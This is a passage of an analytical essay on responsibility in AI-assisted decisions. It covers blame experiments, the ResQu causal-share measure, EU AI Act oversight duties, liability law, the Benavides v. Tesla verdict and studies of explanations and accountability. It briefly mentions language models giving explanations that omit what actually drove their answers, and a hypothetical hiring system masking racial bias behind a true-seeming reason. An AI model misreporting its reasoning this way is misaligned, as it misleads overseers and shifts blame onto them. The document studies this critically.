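Vasquez was partly to blame, since she could have watched the road. But Uber had given her a job that people do badly, watching alone for hours over a machine that seldom needs help. She may also have taken some blame that belonged to the company. A doctor with AI advice on her screen may be even more exposed to blame, because she approves each decision and her name is on the report.

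### Whom do observers blame?

Awad and colleagues asked people about imaginary crashes in which a car with two drivers killed a pedestrian. One driver steered and the other could step in, and either could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver far more, whether human or machine. Participants blamed the human more when both drivers made mistakes.

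| Study (both drivers at fault) | Participants | Extra blame for the human, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Short description | 786 | 16.9 |
| 2. Short description | 382 | 17.5 |
| 3. Choice between killing one person and five | 389 | 3.6 |
| 4. Realistic newspaper article | 375 | 10.7 |
| 5. Newspaper article, representative US sample | 2,000 | 2.6 |

The difference came mainly from leniency towards the machine. In the first study, participants gave a machine driver 68 points when its back-up was also a machine, but 57 for the same mistake when the back-up was a human. Awad and colleagues conclude that juries may be too lenient towards manufacturers and that regulators should set safety standards instead. The representative sample supports this conclusion only weakly, because a gap of 2.6 points is unlikely to be due to chance but also unlikely to decide many cases.

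People do not generally blame machines less than humans. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, 198 participants read about crashes with a single driver, and they blamed a machine more than a human for the same mistake. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham found no difference in blame between humans and machines. Their 628 participants judged cases from driving, medicine and the military, and blamed whichever party had broken a norm. The more they blamed one party, the less they blamed the other.

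Two other experiments come closer to Elish's idea. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, participants mainly blamed the driver, even though they recognised that the automation had made it harder for her to avoid the crash. In *The Conflict Between People’s Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, participants held a supervisor more responsible, and the other people and organisations connected with the AI less responsible, when the AI worked under supervision than when it was fully autonomous. Giving an AI system a human supervisor may therefore move blame away from the company that built it, even if the supervisor can do little.

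How experimenters describe the person's role also affects how observers assign responsibility. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* reports an experiment in which about 300 people read about a legal decision made with low, moderate or high AI involvement. As AI involvement increased, their ratings of the human's responsibility on a seven-point scale fell from 5.56 to 4.44 and then 3.87, while the AI's rose from 1.99 to 4.76. But the descriptions with more AI involvement also gave the human less authority, so participants may have been responding to the human's stated lack of control. Real decision-makers often keep full formal authority while losing influence in practice.

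### Measuring a person's causal share

Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, two engineers at Tel Aviv University, have proposed a way to measure that influence. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, ask how much uncertainty about the final decision remains once we know what the system advised. They use entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. If *Z* is the final decision and *p*(*z*) is the probability of each possible decision, its entropy is

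H(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*z*) × log₂ *p*(*z*)

A decision that is equally likely to be yes or no has an entropy of 1 bit, and one that is certain has an entropy of zero. If *Y* is the system's output, the person's causal share is

share = H(*Z* | *Y*) / H(*Z*)

The numerator is the average entropy left in the decision once we know the output. The share is 0 if the output fully determines the decision and 1 if the decision is statistically independent of the output.

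Suppose a CT tool reports a bleed on half of a set of difficult scans, and a doctor's decisions match its advice 90% of the time, whichever way it goes. Before we know the advice, her decision has an entropy of 1 bit. Once we know it, the entropy is

−(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1) = 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.47

Her share is therefore 0.47. She departed from the advice in only 10% of the cases, but we cannot predict which ones, and that accounts for almost half of the original uncertainty. The share is not the percentage of cases she decided. If she always followed the advice, it would be 0.

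The doctor's share also depends on how common each decision is. Suppose the tool and the doctor each report a bleed on only 10% of scans and still agree on 90%. They would agree on 82% by chance, so her decisions are less closely tied to the advice than before, and her share rises to 0.81. A hospital therefore cannot calculate its doctors' share just from how often they agree with a tool.

### Do people know how much they contribute?

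In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) compared the share of responsibility people ought to have with the share they took and the share they thought they had. Sixty students played factory inspectors, judging from a rectangle's length whether an item was defective. A red or green light showed a system's verdict. The experimenters set how hard the rectangles were to tell apart, so some students could reach about 87% accuracy alone and others only about 69%. Each student used two systems, one with 87% accuracy and one with 69%.

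The model predicts the share that a perfectly rational person would take. The last column gives students' average ratings of their own contribution, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Student's accuracy alone | System's accuracy | Predicted share | Measured share | Own rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69% | 69% | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| 69% | 87% | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| 87% | 69% | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| 87% | 87% | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

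The ratings followed the measured shares quite closely, so students had a fair idea of how much they were contributing. They were worse at judging how much they should contribute. The weaker students with the better system told defective from intact items less well than it did, so they should have left nearly everything to it. Their share was almost four times the predicted one, and they would have done better to copy the system's light.

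The predictions assume that the person and the system's designers have the same priorities. Douer and Meyer also calculated the effect of giving the better system a much stronger bias towards catching defects, making it flag 99.6% of defective items but also 65% of intact ones. A weak student's predicted share then rises from 12% to 73%, because she now learns little from a red light. A doctor who weighs missed cancers differently from her tool's developer may likewise need to rely more on her own judgement, even if the tool reads the images better than she does.

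People who watch a decision may judge responsibility differently from those who make it. In *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2020), 60 engineering students worked in pairs, with one doing the inspection task with a system's help while the other watched. Both groups gave broadly similar ratings of the person's responsibility. But those who did the task tended to attribute bad outcomes to the system more than to their own limits, and those who watched gave too little weight to how good the system was. Douer and Meyer report a similar pattern in a factory control room, where managers held operators more responsible for bad outcomes than the model justified. Such a manager could blame an operator who had been right to trust the system.

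### Why a causal share is not a moral verdict

The measure records how far a person's decisions vary independently of the advice, regardless of whether the person had good reasons for them. A careful doctor who examined every scan and found the tool right each time would have a share of 0. A careless colleague who reversed one result in ten at random, without looking at the scans, would have a share of 0.47.

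Calling this measure "causal" overstates what it shows. Suppose a doctor never looks at the tool's advice, and she and the tool are each right on 90% of a balanced set of scans, with independent errors. They will agree on 82% of scans because both are usually right. The measure would put her share of responsibility at 0.68 rather than 1, even though the tool had no influence on her. To find out how much advice changes a doctor's decisions, a hospital would have to compare the decisions she makes with and without it.

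The share is also an average over many cases, so it cannot settle who caused one patient's injury, which is usually what a court needs to know. A low share can itself be somebody's fault. A doctor who approves results without reading them has a share of 0 because she neglected her duty. Another doctor may have the same share because her hospital gives her only two minutes for each scan, which leaves no time to check. Douer and Meyer distinguish causal responsibility from moral and legal responsibility, and note that the law may hold a person fully responsible for an outcome she contributed very little to.

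The measure is more useful before anything goes wrong. If a hospital says that its doctors control every diagnosis, but their measured share is close to 0, the hospital should find out why. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019), an early application of the model, calls its work an initial step and calls for tests with more complex automation.

### Oversight duties in the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider, who develops a high-risk system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Article 26(2) requires the deployer, who uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

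Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" that they may tend to over-rely on the system, which it calls automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. The Act names no other cognitive bias, and they found no explanation for the choice in its legislative history.

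The Digital Omnibus postponed these duties. They will now apply to lending and hiring tools from 2 December 2027, and will normally apply to medical devices such as the CT tool from 2 August 2028.

Laux and Ruschemeier's main criticism is that the provider alone has the duty to address automation bias, when the deployer should share it or even bear it instead. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the deployer controls workload, training and working conditions, which also affect automation bias. The provider of the CT tool, for example, cannot give a doctor more than two minutes per scan. They think Articles 14 and 26 can be read together as obliging deployers to address automation bias too, although Article 26 does not mention it.

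Providers may also treat a warning as enough to meet the duty. That might achieve little, since the word "Verify" did not measurably help Skitka's students. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the Act requires measures that work, because Article 14 demands effective oversight. They also warn that a provider might make overseers so doubtful that they reject good advice.

Proving a breach would be hard. Suppose a doctor reports a bleed on a healthy scan that the tool had wrongly flagged. Tests might show that doctors make this mistake on 10 of 100 such scans without the tool and on 40 of 100 when it wrongly flags them. If its flags never prevent a mistake, they cause 30 of the 40 errors, and the other 10 would have happened anyway. Nobody could tell from these results whether the flag caused this doctor's error. Such tests are also too slow and expensive for most disputes. Laux and Ruschemeier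 expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could look at overseers' training or at time stamps that show how quickly they approved results.

Sometimes a decision has no agreed right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring tool whose provider counts selection as fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's. If the tool picks four of ten men and three of ten women, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, which fails the test. An overseer might still judge the selection fair, and EU discrimination law does not bind her to the provider's threshold. If she accepts the tool's list, it is hard to tell whether she was biased or simply disagreed with the provider about fairness.

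### Green's case against relying on oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 policies that require some form of human oversight and argues that people mostly cannot provide the oversight required. The policies depend on officials to notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes, but the evidence suggests that people do this badly.

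Green thinks such a policy can be worse than useless. An agency that might have hesitated to adopt a flawed algorithm can justify it by pointing to the official who checks its output. If the algorithm then harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame that official. The Wisconsin Supreme Court's ruling in *Loomis* carries both risks, because it allowed judges to use a secret score as long as they did not let it determine the sentence.

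The experiments only partly support Green's first claim. In some of the tasks that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, people working with AI did better than either people or the AI alone. An overseer's usefulness depends on the task and on what she can check. Green's argument is strongest where an agency has never tested whether its overseers are useful.

He proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it must show why the algorithm is appropriate for the decision and provide evidence that its form of oversight works. The public would review this case before the agency could go ahead. This moves responsibility from the official who oversees the algorithm to the institution that gave her that role. It also takes time, and an agency could run a weak test and present it as proof. Laux and Ruschemeier more modestly propose that the technical standards for applying the AI Act should refer to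 the latest research on automation bias and hold both providers and deployers accountable.

### Can an injured person sue the maker?

Oversight rules try to prevent harm, while liability rules determine who pays for it. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states must apply it to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but she need not prove that the maker was careless.

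This is a heavy burden for a patient who knows nothing about neural networks, and the directive eases it. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the maker refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that her claim is likely true.

If a defective tool and a careless doctor together injure a patient, she can claim full compensation from the tool's maker, who may then try to recover part of it from the doctor or hospital. This makes it harder for a company to use the doctor as a crumple zone, at least for compensation.

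But a tool can give a wrong result without being defective, because a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. The imaginary CT tool misses two of every 20 bleeds, but a court might not find it defective if its maker stated this clearly and no better tool was available. If the doctor was also reasonable to rely on the tool, the patient may have nobody to sue, which is a legal counterpart of the philosophers' responsibility gap.

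The directive covers death, injury, and damage to property and data. A loan applicant who suffered only discrimination or financial loss could not claim under it. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to sue anyone whose fault in developing or using an AI system caused harm, partly by letting courts presume a causal link. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, so claims based on fault still depend on each country's own law.

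### Doctors who follow or reject advice

A patient who sues a doctor usually has to show that the doctor fell below the standard of a reasonably competent colleague. In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Price, Gerke and Cohen argued that under US law this standard favours conventional treatment. A doctor who follows an AI's unusual recommendation and harms the patient risks liability, while one who ignores the recommendation and gives standard care generally avoids liability, even if the AI was right. The safest use of AI is then to confirm what the doctor would have done anyway, which gives up much of its benefit. This could change if relying on an AI tool becomes standard care.

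Jurors may be less conservative than this analysis suggests. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked a representative sample of 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. An AI had recommended either standard or unusual care, and the doctor had accepted or rejected its advice. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more favourably if he accepted. When it recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice and giving standard care did not similarly protect him.

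Rejecting correct AI advice can make a person especially likely to be held liable. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 US adults to imagine a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer. In the brain bleed case, about 56% sided with the patient when no AI was involved, compared with about 73% when an AI had found the bleed and about 50% when the AI had also missed it. The difference between 50% and 56% could easily be due to chance, so it is unclear whether the AI's miss protected the radiologist.

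The radiologist had missed the same bleed in every version. If real juries react like this, the easiest way for radiologists to protect themselves is to act on every flag, since a lawsuit over a missed bleed is more likely than one over an unnecessary second look. With the imaginary CT tool, that would mean acting on 98 false alarms to avoid rejecting 18 correct flags. Bernstein and colleagues found that participants tended to be more lenient when they also learned the AI's error rates, which suggests that lawyers should present these rates in court. In both experiments, however, people read short descriptions and gave individual opinions, while real jurors hear experts from both sides and deliberate together.

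Hospitals can be liable as well, both for the negligence of the doctors they employ and for their own. A patient might argue that her hospital gave the doctor too little time to check the tool's results. The AI Act's requirement of adequate training and support may eventually help show what a reasonable hospital should have done.

### Benavides v. Tesla

An American jury has quantified how responsibility divides between a person and a machine's maker. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S equipped with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, in Key Largo, Florida. According to Insurance Journal (2026), he bent down to look for his phone and went through an intersection at about 62 mph. The car hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring Dillon Angulo.

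In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee responsible for the rest. *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports awards of $19.5 million to Benavides's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. The first two awards total $42.6 million, which is Tesla's share of about $129 million in losses. Under the EU's new rules, a maker whose defective product contributed to such a crash could owe the victims full compensation, whatever the driver's share of responsibility.

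The jury assigned the driver twice as much responsibility as the manufacturer, which is broadly what Awad and colleagues would have predicted. But Awad and colleagues also expected juries to put too little pressure on manufacturers, and $200 million in punitive damages does not fit that prediction well. A single verdict cannot confirm or refute either prediction.

The Washington Legal Foundation, an advocacy group that supports Tesla, argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that there is no basis for punishing Tesla when the jury held the driver primarily responsible. But a company can contribute less to a crash than the driver and still have behaved badly enough to deserve punishment. The family's lawyers make a similar argument, saying that the jury heard enough evidence to conclude that McGee had been misled about Autopilot's safety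 and that defects in the car led to the crash (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026). If Tesla encouraged him to trust the system too much, Tesla is partly responsible for his over-reliance.

The trial judge, Beth Bloom, upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the federal Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. Tesla blames the driver's recklessness rather than any defect, according to *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026). Business groups support Tesla in a U.S. Chamber of Commerce brief. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If only Tesla's share of the compensation counts,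 that limit would reduce the punitive damages from $200 million to about $128 million. The appeal was still pending in autumn 2026.

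## Do remedies for one problem worsen another?

Without waiting for a court to divide the blame, hospitals and developers can explain the AI's advice, remind doctors that they will answer for mistakes, or block dangerous options. Each measure is meant to solve one of the three problems with AI-assisted decisions but may make another worse.

### Why responsibility might require an explanation

Baum and colleagues give two reasons for wanting someone to be responsible for high-stakes decisions. People who expect to be blamed for bad decisions have an incentive to decide carefully, and anyone wronged by a decision should be able to demand an apology. Their example is April, a Black job applicant rejected by a biased hiring system. If nobody is responsible, she is in the same position as the victim of a natural disaster, even though many people built and used the system that harmed her.

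The system's developers may not be the right people to bear this responsibility. Even if they tested it thoroughly, they may have been unable to foresee how it would treat an unusual combination of characteristics. Baum and colleagues therefore want a person, in this case a recruiter called Herbert, to make the final decision.

To be responsible for what he does, Herbert must make the final decision and also be in a position to know what he is doing. Suppose someone flips a light switch and, through a fault nobody could have foreseen, electrocutes her neighbour. She is responsible for turning on the light but not for the electrocution. Similarly, if Herbert follows the advice of an accredited system, he knows that he is rejecting April but not that he is discriminating against her. He would learn this from an explanation that mentioned her race, and one that mentioned her college and postcode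 might at least make him suspicious.

Baum and colleagues' second argument concerns disagreement. Suppose Herbert ranks April among the top three applicants and the system does not. His reasons are good but not conclusive. The system may be biased, or its ranking may reflect the fact that applicants with her strengths soon leave for better jobs. Herbert cannot tell which, so his choice would be arbitrary whichever ranking he followed. If the system had also ranked her in the top three, its advice would have changed nothing. Baum and colleagues conclude that unexplained advice is either pointless or undermines the responsibility Herbert is there to bear.

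They think he needs the system's reasons, including each one's weight and whether it counted for or against April. He could then see whether he and the system differ on the facts or on what the facts mean. For example, both might have the information that April's mother bribed Yale to admit her. The system disregards the degree because of the bribe and also counts the bribe as evidence against April's integrity. Herbert, who has few morals, thinks it shows that she comes from a useful family. If he learned only that the system would have recommended April without the bribe, he could not tell which of these roles the bribe had played.

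One objection is that Herbert could follow whichever of them has the better record. Baum and colleagues accept that this sometimes works, but reply that the records may be equally good or unknown. This reply is stronger for hiring than for radiology, because a company rarely learns how well rejected applicants would have done, while a hospital can often find out later whether a patient was bleeding. But a good record does not answer their first argument, because a system that is usually right could still discriminate against April without Herbert knowing.

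### When the explanation is false

Baum and colleagues require an explanation to name information that contributed to the recommendation, but the experiments with hints showed that language models' explanations often leave out what influenced their answers.

Suppose the system rejects April because of her race but explains that she has less work experience than the other applicants. Herbert checks, finds that this is true and follows the advice. The explanation has made him more confident without helping him see that he is discriminating. The company can also point out that he received an explanation and checked it. He may then be blamed for a fault that the explanation hid from him, which would make him a moral crumple zone.

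If Herbert really rejected April for her lack of experience, he is plausibly responsible for rejecting her on that ground, whatever influenced the system. But the system might flag missing experience only when the applicant is Black. Herbert would then apply a reasonable standard unequally, and he could discover this only by comparing many applicants.

Explanations that reveal some of the bias can also reassure people too much. Suppose bias caused 10 of 100 rejections, and the explanations reveal it in four of those 10. Six of the other 96 rejections are still biased. An explanation that shows no bias therefore lowers the chance of bias from 10% to about 6%, but Herbert may treat it as proof that there was none.

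Developers often cannot read a neural network's reasons directly, so Baum and colleagues suggest building a simpler model that makes nearly the same recommendations in similar cases, and taking the reasons from it. But Rudin's re-arrest example shows that a simple model can match another model's predictions and still give the wrong reasons for them. An explanation produced this way might therefore fail Baum and colleagues' condition for responsibility. A model that people can read directly would avoid this problem.

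### Do explanations make people less critical?

Even a true explanation could make people less careful if they take it as a sign that the AI is competent. In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues asked 200 people online to judge whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000. After deciding alone, participants saw an AI's answer and could change their own. About half also saw SHAP values for the car's features. The AI was 98% accurate in tests, but the experimenters altered its inputs so that its answers were wrong for half of the cars.

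Participants who saw explanations found the AI more transparent. Those who found it more transparent also trusted its competence more and considered it more responsible for the outcome. Participants with either of these attitudes switched more often from a right answer to a wrong one. But among participants with similar trust and views about responsibility, those who found the AI more transparent made fewer such switches.

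Matschak and colleagues estimated the strength of each path between perceived transparency and wrong switches. The numbers give the change in one measure, in standard deviations, that goes with a change of one standard deviation in another:

direct path = −0.255

through trust = 0.796 × 0.265 = 0.211

through responsibility = 0.664 × 0.327 = 0.217

total = −0.255 + 0.211 + 0.217 = 0.173

On this account, seeing how the AI works helps people resist wrong advice, but it also increases trust and shifts responsibility, and together these effects outweigh the benefit.

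The experiment does not establish that explanations cause all this. Matschak and colleagues randomly assigned participants to see explanations or not, but they could not assign them to trust the AI or to hold it responsible. Some people may be inclined to defer, and so both trust the AI more and switch more often. Seeing explanations correlated at only about 0.1 with trust, with responsibility and with wrong switches, and with 200 participants each of these correlations could be due to chance. The correlation with wrong switches corresponds to about 0.3 more wrong switches per person over the 12 cars.

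The direct benefit is also uncertain because it appears only after statistical adjustment for trust and responsibility. Without that adjustment, people who found the AI more transparent made slightly more wrong switches. They also made more right switches, with a total association of almost the same size (0.174). We would expect this if they were simply more willing to change their answers.

How much harm this willingness does depends on how often the AI is right. Participants switched correctly an average of 0.6 times and wrongly 1.0 times, so this AI's advice made them worse at the task. If the AI had been right 90% of the time, most switches would have been improvements.

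### Can a doctor trust a tool and still question it?

*Attitudinal Tensions in the Joint Pursuit of Explainable and Trusted AI* (*Minds and Machines*, 2023) argues that trusting an AI tool and making good use of its explanations require conflicting attitudes. It adopts Nguyen's view that to trust something is to stop questioning whether it will do its job. But an explanation improves a decision only if the decision-maker examines it critically. Developers who want a doctor to trust a tool and also scrutinise its explanations are therefore asking her to question it and not question it at the same time.

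Ferrario and Loi had already noted that studying an explanation is a form of monitoring. They asked when explanations help create trust, while the 2023 paper examines whether explanations are still useful once trust exists. It describes Zoe, a clinician whose experience helped shape the tool she uses. Because the tool fits her needs well, she is more likely to stop questioning it. Involving doctors in development might therefore lead them to ignore the explanations, even though it is usually considered good practice.

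Many researchers use "trust" to mean appropriate reliance, which does not conflict with asking questions. But this definition does not give doctors more time to ask them. A hospital usually buys a tool partly to save time, and a doctor who carefully studies every explanation may save none.

A doctor could also alternate between the two attitudes. *Caveat Usor* recommends "epistemic vigilance", which would mean trusting the advice and examining the explanation only when something looked wrong. The argument allows this, since it only rules out holding both attitudes at the same time. But if wrong advice came with a plausible explanation, she would have no reason to stop trusting it.

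The paper suggests that different people could hold the two attitudes. The doctor could trust the tool while a safety officer studies the explanations for a sample of scans. This might catch more faults than a busy doctor would, and investigators could still use the explanations after an accident, as could patients who want to contest a decision. But the doctor would no longer know the tool's reasons when she decides. On Baum and colleagues' view, she might then not be directly responsible for following it, so this arrangement could bring back the problem of responsibility.

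### Does responsibility make people more careful?

In Skitka's experiment, students who felt that the aid let them offload responsibility made more errors, so giving responsibility back to users seems an obvious remedy. Matschak and colleagues suggest telling users that the final decision remains theirs, or requiring them to justify changing their first answer, but they tested neither approach.

In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that people made fewer automation errors when they were held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Wilkins, in a university thesis, cites this experiment and older work by Philip Tetlock as evidence that accountability can improve performance. In Tetlock's work, accountability reduced some biases and led to more complex thinking.

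Professional pilots did not respond in the same way. In the simulator experiment with the false fire warning, Mosier and colleagues also varied how accountable the pilots were, and this had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots work under strict accountability every day, so the experiment may have added little to it. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to check it against other instruments, and they made fewer errors. Mosier and colleagues found this only in a later analysis, and conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

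Telling people that they are responsible for a decision may not make them check the information behind it more carefully. In *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), participants chose among job applicants with the help of an AI-based dashboard. Some received general information about the system, some were told that it could make errors, and others were told that they were responsible for the decision. Those told about possible errors checked the applicants' data more thoroughly, but to the experimenters' surprise, those told about their responsibility did not. Participants who checked more also tended to choose more suitable applicants.

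A financial penalty did not help much either, although it is harder to ignore than a reminder. In one experiment in *Raising the Stakes* (Haduong and Smith, 2024), 85 online workers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice from an AI that was wrong about half of the time. Some received a fixed payment. The others lost 80 cents from a bonus for each mistake on half of the reviews, and 10 cents for each mistake on the rest.

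Haduong and Smith conclude that high stakes led people to use the advice more appropriately. With the 80-cent penalty, people accepted correct advice more often than with fixed pay (a higher RAIR), but they did not resist wrong advice more often (the same RSR). With the 10-cent penalty, their acceptance of correct advice did not clearly change, and they resisted wrong advice less often than with fixed pay.

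These effects were tiny. A randomly chosen result from the 80-cent group would be higher than one from the fixed-pay group only about two percentage points more often than it would be lower. The penalties also did not clearly improve accuracy, which was 49% with them and 48% without, no better than flipping a coin.

The results make more sense if we separate the motive to check from the ability to check. In the earlier calculation, responsibility can increase the benefit of catching an error, but it does not make checking easier. A student in a simulated cockpit could look at a gauge that was always right, but someone reading a fake hotel review has nothing similar to consult, so a larger penalty only makes her try harder at a task she cannot do. Kupfer and colleagues' warning about errors may have worked because it made participants think they were more likely to find one. Their reminder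 about responsibility may have failed because participants faced no consequences for choosing badly. No experiment has tested this explanation directly.

Pressure from responsibility can also lead people to rely on AI less appropriately. Haduong and Smith describe a survey by Gazit and colleagues that found this effect among managers, though it asked them what they would do and did not observe them. Radiologists who act on every flag because they fear juries would miss fewer bleeds, but they would not be relying on the tool more wisely.

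Making people responsible can also be unfair. Baum and colleagues admit that blame could motivate even people who do not deserve it, but they find this unpalatable. If a doctor has two minutes for each scan and no way to check the tool, making her responsible might frighten her into trying harder without giving her a fair chance to succeed.

### Safer decisions with less responsibility

Cummings warned in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006) that decision aids could weaken their users' sense of responsibility and so erode accountability. A recent experiment suggests that the safest designs may do this the most.

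Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, asked 274 people to oversee a delivery drone in ten short videos. In each video the drone got into trouble, for example because of bad weather, and participants had seven seconds to choose an action or reject all of them. The screen always listed six actions. Some participants could choose any of the six. For others, a simulated AI had disabled those it classified as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. The action that would save the drone was always available in the first nine videos, but in the tenth the drone crashed whatever participants did.

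People allowed only one action made better and faster decisions than the other groups. They also felt less responsible for the crash, less able to have prevented it and less sure why it happened. The groups with two, four and six actions did not differ measurably in accuracy, speed or sense of responsibility. Leaving people some choice therefore preserved their sense of responsibility but did not make the drone safer.

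The gain in accuracy was to be expected, because the AI made no mistakes in the nine videos that counted, and participants with one permitted action just had to accept it. With a less reliable AI, their only alternative to a wrong action would have been to refuse it, and refusing did not save the drone either. They rejected the permitted action in only 22 of about 700 decisions.

Feeling less responsible may also have been the right reaction, since nobody could have prevented the final crash. Participants with six options couldn't prevent it either, but they felt more responsible because they believed they had a real choice. A company could exploit this by leaving overseers a second option that is obviously useless. Faas and colleagues call such options pseudo-choices and think they should not satisfy the AI Act. Pseudo-choices would make the overseer feel responsible, and perhaps look responsible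 to others, without giving her more control.

Participants with one option felt less responsible, but they did not hold the developer more responsible than the other groups did. Faas and colleagues ask whether the law should require human oversight at all when a safe design leaves the overseer little to contribute.

### Keeping a less accurate person in charge

The same question arises whenever the AI alone is more accurate than a person using it. Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of many experiments and found that this was true on average when the AI also outperformed people working alone. In the insurance example, the AI alone gets 800 of 1,000 claims right, while the officer's colleague, who overrules it at random, gets 760 right, so the company makes 40 more wrong decisions by keeping the colleague involved.

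Baum et al.'s two reasons for wanting someone to be responsible are also reasons to keep the colleague in charge. If the AI decided alone, 200 people would receive wrong decisions, and nobody would be directly responsible for them. With the colleague in charge, 240 people would receive wrong decisions, but each of them could hold him to account. The extra 40 would receive wrong decisions so that the other 200 had someone to blame, and it is doubtful that those 40 would agree to this.

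They also probably would not get the responsibility they wanted. The colleague cannot tell when the AI is wrong, so his choices when he disagrees with it are arbitrary. By Baum and colleagues' own argument, he is therefore not directly responsible for those choices. The more skilled officer, who gets 820 right by following the AI only when it is confident, has a reason for overruling it and also improves the results. In this example, a person's contribution to both accuracy and responsibility depends on knowing when to reject the AI's advice.

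The two conflict when a person has good reasons for her judgment but the AI is more accurate. For example, the dermatologist diagnoses 90% of skin images correctly, and her tool diagnoses 95% correctly. If she always relies on what she can see and explain, she can justify every diagnosis, but she will misdiagnose 100 of 1,000 patients where the tool would misdiagnose 50. If she always defers to the tool, she can justify a diagnosis only by citing the tool's record, and she may be responsible for deferring but not for the diagnosis.

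One argument for keeping the doctor in charge is that the tool's test results describe normal conditions. A new scanner or a faulty update could make the tool much worse, and she might notice. Suppose she adds four errors per 1,000 scans when the tool works normally and prevents 100 per 1,000 when it is faulty. Keeping her in charge then reduces total errors if the tool is faulty for more than about 4% of scans. But regular audits might find the fault at a lower cost, and a doctor who has come to trust the tool may not notice it.

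The AI may also be accurate about only part of the decision. For the frail patient considering surgery, a hospital could let the AI predict her chance of survival while she and her doctor decide whether to operate.

The case against keeping a person in charge is strongest when the task is narrow, later events show whether the decision was right, and mistakes cause serious harm. A patient with an undetected bleed gains little from knowing that the doctor who missed it had reasons. Other arrangements can also serve some of the purposes of individual responsibility. The law can require compensation without proof of fault, and the hospital can be held responsible for choosing and testing the tool. Baum and colleagues accept that compensation may sometimes make up for having nobody to hold responsible.

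They also accept that full automation is sometimes better. If driverless cars proved clearly safer than human drivers, and there was too little time for a person to use an explanation and take over, it might be right to let the cars drive and tolerate the responsibility gap. The same goes for trivial decisions, such as which film to recommend. But they think such cases are few, and they do not extend the argument to autonomous weapons because they consider the stakes too high.

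A defendant awaiting sentence has a stronger claim to have a person responsible for the decision than a patient awaiting a scan result. He wants a fair sentence as well as an accurate estimate of his risk, and no later event will show whether the sentence was fair. He can reasonably want a judge who has to give her reasons, even if an AI predicts re-arrest better than she does. But the judge must be able to depart from the AI's estimate and understand the case well enough to know when she should. If she always follows the estimate, she is responsible in name only, and the defendant doesn't get the benefit of her judgement.
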